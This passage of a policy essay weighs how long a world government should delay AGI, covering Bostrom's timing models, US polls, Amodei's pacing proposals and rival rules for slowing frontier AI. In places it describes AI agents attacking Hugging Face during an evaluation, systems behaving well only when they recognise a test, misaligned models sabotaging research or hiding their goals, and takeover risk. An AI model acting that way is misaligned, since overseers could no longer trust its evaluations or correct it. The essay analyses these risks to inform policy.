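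Their main result also concerns dangers that come from having a technology, such as a stock of nuclear weapons. Launching AGI is more like a single dangerous experiment. They analyse such experiments separately, letting the yearly risk grow with Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ sets how steeply risk rises with it. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and so doubles the total. People who want to wait believe that AGI resembles the second case, because a hurried developer would skip safety research that takes time. The revision accepts, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that when risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the experiments more dangerous, and there can be a limit to how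 fast it is safe to go.

A sensible planner would respond to faster experiments by spending more on safety, which can make speed less harmful, according to the paper. But this result relies partly on measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases. It does not apply to safety equipment that every laboratory needs separately. AI safety research probably includes both kinds of protection.

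The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together. If protective measures improve at their own pace, perhaps because institutions need years to learn, then accelerating everything else can be disastrous, and in one of the authors' examples it reduces the chance of survival to zero. The authors note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of all research. A world government could similarly delay AGI while medical research continued without it. The authors would accept such a targeted measure if it slowed general progress only slightly, and whether it would do so depends on how much future progress would come from AGI.

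Finally, they assume that governments choose safety policies well, or eventually will. A well-governed world authority would meet that condition far better than today's governments do. It would also be better at identifying dangerous technologies, so it would have less need to speed up all technology to escape the danger from a few.

### What the public has agreed to

A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is very likely to succeed. The people building AGI have not asked permission from the eight billion others who would share the risk, and that would be a reason to stop them even if they had judged the odds correctly. Häggström's test would need a global vote. Until there is one, opinion polls are the best available evidence of whether people would consent, and most of them come from the United States.

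In an autumn 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. People under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Bostrom's analysis of who gains from haste would predict this age difference, though young people also have longer careers to lose. In February, well before Amodei called for pacing, 63 per cent had already given the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

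In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, and that 86 per cent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

These results make it hard for any developer to claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk, but they are much weaker evidence for a long delay. People who say AI is moving "too fast" could want six more months or fifty more years. When the polling firm Public First asked about a pause in September, 48 per cent were in favour, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent did not know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, according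 to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some want this for reasons other than catastrophic risk. A truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that he worried most about losing his job. None of the pollsters asked people to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the lives that new medicine might save, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people who would share that risk and the benefits of the medicine.

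Even a perfect worldwide poll would not settle what counts as consent. If everyone must agree, nobody may ever launch AGI, but no government may forcibly delay it either. If a majority is enough, voters could approve a launch at a 5 per cent risk or refuse one at 0.1 per cent. The demand for consent is a strong objection to letting a few companies decide, but an accountable world government could meet it without waiting very long if its citizens were willing to take the risk.

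### A ban, and how to end it

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban for a different reason. Developers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, not by writing its goals into it line by line. They cannot tell from those numbers what it will pursue once it is far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to be strange and to leave no room for people, and humanity to get only one attempt. They conclude that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

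If they are right about the risk, the disagreement over how much to value future people hardly matters. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, a launch at a 99 per cent risk would reduce average remaining life from 40 years to 14, so even someone who cared only about people now alive should refuse. But their case depends on that estimate, and a reader who puts the risk at 10 per cent needs some other reason to wait for decades.

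The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, does not depend on such a high estimate. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

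The signatories describe the statement differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both descriptions are fair, because development would stop now, and whether it ever resumed would depend on how demanding people were about the conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk should be very low but need not be zero.

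A world government that adopted the statement would have to decide how low the risk must be and who counts as a scientist when judging consensus. A stubborn minority of researchers could hold up a launch that most of their colleagues thought safe. The public could withhold its approval for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as unemployment. The institute has also been too quick to say what the public wants. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but the institute's poll found only that 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Many people who dislike that would be content with regulation. More relevantly, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

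Several signatories believe the prohibition would sacrifice little, because it would still allow narrower AI tools that help cure diseases. The historian Yuval Noah Harari considers superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for that reason. If he is right, a government could wait until the risk is very small without giving up much medical progress. Otherwise, while scientists are still trying to agree that superintelligence is safe, people will die of diseases it could have cured.

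## The case for slowing down only at the most dangerous stage

A month of delay may improve safety far more at one stage of AI development than at another. If so, a world government could keep building AI and delay only at the stage when researchers can learn the most, instead of choosing between launching soon and waiting for decades. People who favour this approach disagree about when that stage comes. Bostrom places it after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Amodei would slow down earlier, as AI takes over more of the work of building better AI.

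### Bostrom's multiphase model

Before AGI exists, safety researchers can test weaker systems and develop methods that they hope will carry over, but they do not know what design AGI will have. Bostrom calls this period Phase 1 and expects moderate progress in it. Phase 2 begins once a developer has AGI that it could deploy, and lasts until the developer deploys it. During Phase 2, researchers can run the real system in confinement, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects an early "safety windfall", followed by slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems. He divides Phase 2 into four parts. The last column of the table adds made-up figures for a system that starts with a launch risk of 20 per cent.

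| Part | Length | Safety progress | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid | 10% after three months |
| 2b | About a year | Fast | 7% after another year |
| 2c | Several years | About as fast as in Phase 1 | 5.4% after another five years |
| 2d | No fixed end | Very slow | Hardly any lower |

Suppose, as in Bostrom's simpler models, that people can expect 40 more years of life without AGI and 1,400 after a successful launch. If the government launches this system at once, average life expectancy is 1,120 years. It rises to 1,252 if the government waits three months and to 1,263 if it waits fifteen months, but falls to 1,138 if it waits more than six years. The best pause lasts fifteen months. After that, another year of research would lower the launch risk by only about a third of a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die at the death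 rate Bostrom assumes.

Bostrom works through eight scenarios, in which AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away and research moves at various speeds. He discounts the future at 3 per cent a year and assumes some aversion to risk. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

The best pause would be shorter if the world became more dangerous around the time AGI arrived, for example because weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely then than a sudden fall, since new medicines take time. But doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. He also gives a political reason to save the pause for late in development. If governments paused too early and learned little, people might decide that pausing was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

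### Hurrying towards AGI in order to pause

In another version of the model, the government can also shorten Phase 1. It is then often best to hurry, because as many people die during a year of delay before AGI as during a year of delay after it. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally be five years away, he finds that the best launch date is only 1.3 years away. If the system in the table were five years off, and research in the meantime cut the risk by 5 per cent a year, a launch after those five years and a fifteen-month pause would give people 1,138 years on average. Reaching AGI immediately and then pausing for fifteen months would give them 1,263, even though the launch risk would be 7 per cent instead of 5.4.

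This advice depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that researchers would get the whole windfall no matter how quickly AGI arrived. But a government that rushed might have AGI before it had secure laboratories, reliable tests or enough people who knew how to use them.

The other assumption is that only the launch can cause an AI catastrophe, so keeping AGI in a laboratory is safe. In the example, the year spent in 2b raises life expectancy by less than 1 per cent. If holding the system for that year carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, launching after three months would be better. The agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026 did so during an evaluation, so a system can do damage before its developer releases it. A government worried about this would want part of its delay to come before AGI.

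Bostrom gives a practical reason for concentrating on the later pause: technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives. This reason applies less to a world government, which would control both phases.

### Testing before a launch

Bostrom also models a government that, unlike the one in these calculations, does not know the launch risk. At first it considers seven levels of risk, from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, equally likely. It tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, the government's average estimate of the risk is 40 per cent. The estimate drops to about 24 per cent if the system passes and rises to about 64 per cent if it fails.

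The government therefore launches early if the system keeps passing tests and waits if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. The expected delay is still short in most cases, and launching within a year or two is usually best unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. Bostrom admits that such tests could identify a terrible system but could rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They would also be useless if the people in charge ignored the results.

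In the model, a dangerous system fails tests at a rate that matches its danger. A real system might behave well only when it recognised a test, and each pass would then make the government more confident for no good reason.

Before Bostrom's model, Alaga and Schuett had proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails.

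### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026 he considered the latest models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

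He also thought the danger had become more urgent. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic said in June that AI had not yet reached what it calls recursive self-improvement, the point at which a system can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

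Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to operate more carefully, spend longer on testing, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

His reasoning is close to Bostrom's, since both want to delay when there is something worth studying. But it doesn't help much in deciding when that is. Researchers will probably learn more from models in 2028 than from those of 2026, so somebody could say then that today's slowdown was wasted on models too simple to be worth studying. The 2023 argument also overlooks work that did not need better models, such as passing laws and training independent inspectors, both of which Amodei now wants done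 quickly.

The slowdown he proposes has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

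Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast. Dean Ball had signed an open letter in favour of pacing that summer. According to a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Someone who wants to wait until the risk is very small would hardly consider that a slowdown.

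### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. They would apply only to companies at the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
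2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
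5. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he did not propose any specific levels.

The fourth principle would keep people involved in a process that AI might otherwise take over. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised". Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a milder, voluntary version. Each company would work out how fast it could safely go and promise not to go faster, unless keeping to that limit would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, an exception that a world government would not need.

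Anthropic has tried some of this itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next generation. These trials are useful, but the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and the training delay is much shorter than the year or two he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

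He still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of Amodei's three reasons depends on rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone, and suspects Amodei would still say no. The other two reasons suggest that too. But they are reasons to build AGI eventually, so a world government could accept both and still pause for a few years.

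### Four ways to enforce a slower pace

Amodei's principles don't specify how much companies would have to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives some tentative numbers.

| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones | It is only a stopgap until better rules are ready |
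| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less capable |
| Lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago, for example, may help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Each company keeps existential risk below, for example, 1% a month | Companies and governments can put pressure on the assessors |

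The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and move towards the risk cap, using either the minimum shares or the lag as an intermediate step. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would therefore pay for all of it and have to share the results with its competitors.

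The nine-month lag has the most effect when AI is rapidly improving itself, which is when it is most needed, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind a new one. If AI improves slowly, the older model is nearly as good and companies lose little. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The group wants most of the delay to come late, after AI has automated software engineering. Haste is more dangerous then, and AI systems can help more with safety research. Under a risk cap, companies could also move ahead when they had good evidence of safety, or reduce the danger without waiting, such as by using safer but less efficient designs.

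A cap of 1 per cent a month would still leave an enormous total risk. In the group's example, if nobody slows AI down, it goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually everything in a year and a half, with a 75 per cent chance that it irreversibly takes over. The cap might reduce that chance to about 40 per cent. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for a year and a half would together create a risk of about 42 per cent. The group admits that the limit is extremely high and notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

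The cap is based on the assumption that the United States must stay ahead of China. A world government could set a far lower cap, but development would then stop until the assessors thought it safe enough to continue. With a low enough cap, slowing down at the dangerous stage becomes much the same as waiting until the risk is very small.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith also expects the first years of a delay to be the most useful. He notes that about 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a delay could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps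 not for decades.

He considers the death rate in Bostrom's model too high, and his own is less than a third of it. Using his rate would not change the best pause for the system in the table if the government cared only about people now alive, because after fifteen months, another year would lower the launch risk by about 0.35 percentage points while 0.75 per cent of people would die. But a government concerned only with the survival of civilisation would compare 0.35 with 0.1 and wait several years longer.

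Carlsmith would have developers meet a safety standard before each new stage, as companies do in aviation and nuclear power. He doubts that a single pause is the right model, and he wants regulators to plan from the start how they will approve the next stage. Because waiting has dangers too, he criticises advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety, or who favour restraint even when the risk is 1 per cent or less without asking how fast it is falling.

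He recommends preparing now, so that governments can slow AI down if they get stronger evidence that they must. He thinks a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. Preventing it for decades would be much harder, because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He also warns that the power to enforce a delay could be abused, or that the delay could help authoritarian states. He accepts that such harms might sometimes outweigh the benefits, even while the risk from misaligned AI remains significant.

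### Objections from people who want a full stop

Alberto observed that readings of Amodei's September essay ranged from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that pacing was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think any plan that relies on studying ever more powerful AI is nowhere near enough. They believe people are not yet intelligent enough to align superintelligence, and that humanity should use a ban to produce more intelligent people, who could then try.

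Carlsmith replies that this would probably take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the enhancements and create more capable people, who would then do the research at the speed of a biological brain. He doubts a ban would last that long, so he would use the time for alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. A world government with perfect enforcement could wait for Yudkowsky and Soares's researchers, so there the dispute is about whether anyone can trust AI to do alignment research. If the AI were misaligned and hid it, much of Bostrom's windfall would not be real.

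Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals but says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. He worries that companies could write risk assessments that satisfy the law but mean little. He also says companies aren't giving evaluators the full access Amodei promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. These are strong objections to the present arrangements. Amodei's promise to stop would be more convincing if he named the test result or incident that would make him stop.

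### Anthropic's stock market listing

The other common suspicion is that pacing serves Anthropic. The company had already filed draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei called for a slower pace, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed in November, before Part 2 came out, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. It also released new frontier models that month.

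Karpf thinks all three of Amodei's steps would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would drop them if they got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. If they earn as much as its staff, he suspects the money will come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, and notes that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it.

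Karpf is right about the incentives, but he goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and in Part 2 Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Rules that Anthropic already follows would still burden its rivals more, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write them. But that doesn't imply that a slowdown would fail to reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project and Carlsmith reached similar conclusions about timing, although Carlsmith also works at Anthropic.

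### Recognising the dangerous stage in time

A government that plans to slow down late has to know when to start. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. In August, its members' median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting immediately was clearly good, while others thought it would make little difference. They worry that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Bostrom also concedes that AGI may not launch at a single moment, because companies may deploy it gradually.

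Some of the proposed rules would work even if no one recognised when the most dangerous stage had begun. A nine-month lag, or a wait of 60 to 90 days after each big advance, can apply from now on and will slow progress most when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project also recommends trying moderate measures now, such as reserving 5 to 20 per cent of computing power for safety research, so that governments know how to do more when they have to.

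A government can also start the pause early on purpose. For the system in the table, an unnecessary extra year before AGI would reduce average life expectancy by about 26 years, while missing the dangerous stage and launching without any pause would reduce it by 143. Starting a year early would therefore be worthwhile if it made the government at least 18 percentage points less likely to miss the stage.

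## How long a single careful authority would wait

A government that pauses at the right stage still has to decide how long to wait. If it knew the risk of launching today and how fast research was reducing that risk, it could calculate the best launch date. Even with the same risk and the same rate of research progress, the best wait can be a few months or several decades, depending mainly on which losses from waiting the government counts.

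### When another year is no longer worth it

Bostrom's simplest timing model has a single launch date. The launch risk today is p₀, and safety research reduces it at a steady yearly rate r. People die at the rate m₀ a year before AGI and m₁ a year after a successful launch. If the government launches after t years, people now alive can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

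years. The term before the plus sign is the time they live before the launch. The rest multiplies the share of them still alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years they could then expect. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If t* is negative, the government should launch at once.

Suppose research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year. The model applies this reduction continuously, so r is about 0.105 rather than 0.1. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400. A government facing a launch risk of 20 per cent should then wait about eight months, and one facing 50 per cent should wait about 9.4 years.

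Both governments launch at the same level of risk. The formula amounts to a rule that they should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

which is 18.6 per cent in this example. The starting risk does not appear in this limit. It affects only how long research takes to get there, and each doubling of it adds 6.6 years.

When the launch risk is 18.6 per cent, another year of research would lower it by just under 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people would die, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2 per cent of people would die because of the wait. The benefit of the research therefore outweighs the deaths from waiting only when the launch risk is above 18.6 per cent.

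Faster research lowers the limit, because each year of waiting achieves more, but it also brings the risk down to the limit sooner, so the longest waits come at moderate speeds. Bostrom finds that a government facing a 50 per cent risk should launch at once if research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, wait 9.4 years if research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, and wait 3.9 years if research cuts it by 50 per cent a year. If research achieves nothing, r is zero and the limit is 97 per cent, as in the go/no-go model. This explains the recommendation that Häggström found so striking, to launch immediately at a risk of 95 per cent. It applies when waiting would reduce the risk extremely slowly or not at all.

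### If only humanity's survival counts

Now suppose that the government ignores individual deaths and wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival. A year's wait then costs only that year's background risk of extinction, u. If a successful launch would end that risk, humanity's chance of surviving is

S(t) = e^(−ut) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)),

which is highest when the launch risk has fallen to u / (u + r). With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the limit is about 0.94 per cent. Reaching it takes about 29 years from a launch risk of 20 per cent and 38 years from 50 per cent. These waiting times are only an illustration, since they combine one of Bostrom's rates of safety progress with somebody else's background risk.

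These waits are sensitive to that background risk. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait is 8 years with a background risk of 1 per cent a year, and 51 years with one of 0.01 per cent a year. Someone who thinks that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could easily end humanity within a century should therefore want AGI much sooner, provided that AGI would prevent such catastrophes.

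Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as earlier work, is based on the same trade-off. Its rule is to keep waiting as long as each year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving until then. In Binder's example, as here, the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, so the highest launch risk worth taking is again about 1 per cent. Binder also pointed out that a government with this goal should always launch eventually, however dangerous AGI remains, because a constant background risk is certain to destroy humanity if it never does.

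In the same model, a single authority might wait longer than a national government. A country that feared nuclear attack would count threats to itself as well as to humanity. If it put its own risk of destruction at 1 per cent a year, it would launch AGI once the launch risk fell to 8.7 per cent. If researchers then published a technique that cut the launch risk from 12 to 6 per cent, the country would launch at once, although humanity would do better if it waited for the risk to fall below 1 per cent. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques can make a catastrophe more likely. A world government would not have this problem, because it would have no survival to protect apart from humanity's.

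### The death rate before AGI

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high, as Carlsmith objected. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of a delay. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, which would mean about 62 million deaths.

At 0.75 per cent a year, the launch risk at which the authority stops waiting falls from 18.6 to 6 per cent. The wait rises from eight months to 11.4 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and from 9.4 to about 20 years if it starts at 50 per cent. The correction matters more here than in the multiphase example because research keeps reducing the risk by 10 per cent every year.

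A constant rate of 0.75 per cent would also be wrong, because it would give people now alive another 133 years on average. The world's death rate stays low partly because children keep being born, and few children die. People now alive are a fixed group who will all get older, so their death rate will rise. The limit can allow for this if m₀ is the group's death rate at launch. If that rate had risen to 1 per cent, the limit would be 8 per cent, and a government that started from a 20 per cent risk would reach it after about eight and a half years. Bostrom's assumption is therefore most misleading about the next decade or two, when the real death rate will be furthest below 2.5 per cent.

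The next table compares four launch dates, assuming the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The last column assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Average remaining life if 2.5% die each year | Average remaining life if 0.75% die each year | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
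| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years | 1,134 years | 81.3% |
| 11.4 years | 6.0% | 999 years | 1,219 years | 92.9% |
| 29 years | 0.94% | 692 years | 1,142 years | 96.2% |

At Bostrom's death rate, waiting eight months adds less than a year to average life expectancy, so a government that cared only about people now alive would lose almost nothing by launching immediately. If it waited 11 years, those people would lose about a tenth of their remaining years. At the lower death rate, an 11-year wait is best for people now alive, and it raises humanity's chance of survival by about four fifths as much as a 29-year wait would.

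This makes the moral disagreement narrower than the gap between eight months and 29 years suggests. With a realistic death rate, a government concerned with people now alive and one concerned with humanity's survival would both wait for most of a decade. They would disagree about whether to wait another 20 years to remove the last few percentage points of risk. That would probably leave people now alive worse off, since even an immediate launch would be better for them than a 29-year wait if more than about a fifth of them died during the wait. On an impersonal view, removing those last few points could still matter far more than those deaths.

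### Impatience, better lives and caution

If people discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, the limit becomes

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

At 3 per cent a year it is 15.1 per cent, which lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years, or from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Impatient people should wait longer because most of what they would gain from a launch is centuries away, and they hardly value those centuries, while a failed launch would kill them now.

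If life after AGI would also be better, impatience can shorten the best wait, because people want the better life to start soon. If life would be twice as good and the launch risk is 50 per cent, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, 6.7 years at 3 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent. Without the improvement, the best wait lengthens from 10.4 to 12.5 years as the discount rate rises.

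Even a perfect life after AGI would not justify launching at every level of risk. As the quality of that life increases, the highest acceptable risk approaches (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r), or about 34 per cent at a 3 per cent discount rate. A government facing a 50 per cent risk would still wait more than three and a half years, however good it expected that life to be. People would lose more by missing a better life, so they have more reason to improve their chance of reaching it.

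Adding Bostrom's usual degree of caution (γ = 0.26) lengthens the wait by 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and by 1.7 years if it starts at 50 per cent. Here are the results for the whole example, which assumes throughout that research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year.

| What the government counts | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 8 months | 9.4 years |
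| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after AGI | None | 6.7 years |
| Discounted years, with better life and some caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Years of life, if only 0.75% of people die each year | 11.4 years | 20 years |
| Humanity's survival alone | 29 years | 38 years |

Bostrom's three adjustments partly cancel out, and none of these combinations changes his original answers by more than three years. Correcting the death rate adds more than ten years, and counting only humanity's survival adds 28. The correction matters less to people who discount the future. With a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after AGI, the lower death rate gives waits of 2.4 and 11 years. Bostrom's many tables vary several things that matter moderately, but they don't vary the two that matter most, which people count and the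 initial death rate. They are therefore not a thorough test of his conclusion that waits should be short.

In a later version, Bostrom lets the death rate drop to 1/1,400 a year before any launch, perhaps because medicine has stopped ageing without AGI. In the simplest model, the limit would then be zero and the government would never launch, since AGI could not lengthen anyone's life. But Bostrom notes that it could be right to launch eventually even if nobody died, because people would still want the better life. With a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after AGI, the limit would be about 11 per cent, and a government facing a 20 per cent risk would take five and a half years to bring it down to that level.

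### Wealth and medicine as reasons to take risks

Economists usually measure the benefits of a new technology in money. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) finds that the extinction risk a planner should accept in return for much faster growth depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everybody. He admits that the risk figure is "completely made up". The planner should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. After that, a 1 per cent risk of losing the year outweighs a 10 per cent rise in consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or six times the average yearly consumption of about $40,000. This ratio rises as people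 get richer, and when the planner should stop depends on how fast it rises.

Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (Bostrom uses the same letter for caution about years of life, so the values in the two models are not comparable.) If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. The planner then uses the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2 per cent. If each year of AI carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, the planner should not use it at all for any of these values of γ.

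In Jones's fuller model, the whole risk comes at once when the planner adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for each of several possible benefits, including an extreme case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| What AI brings | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
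| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

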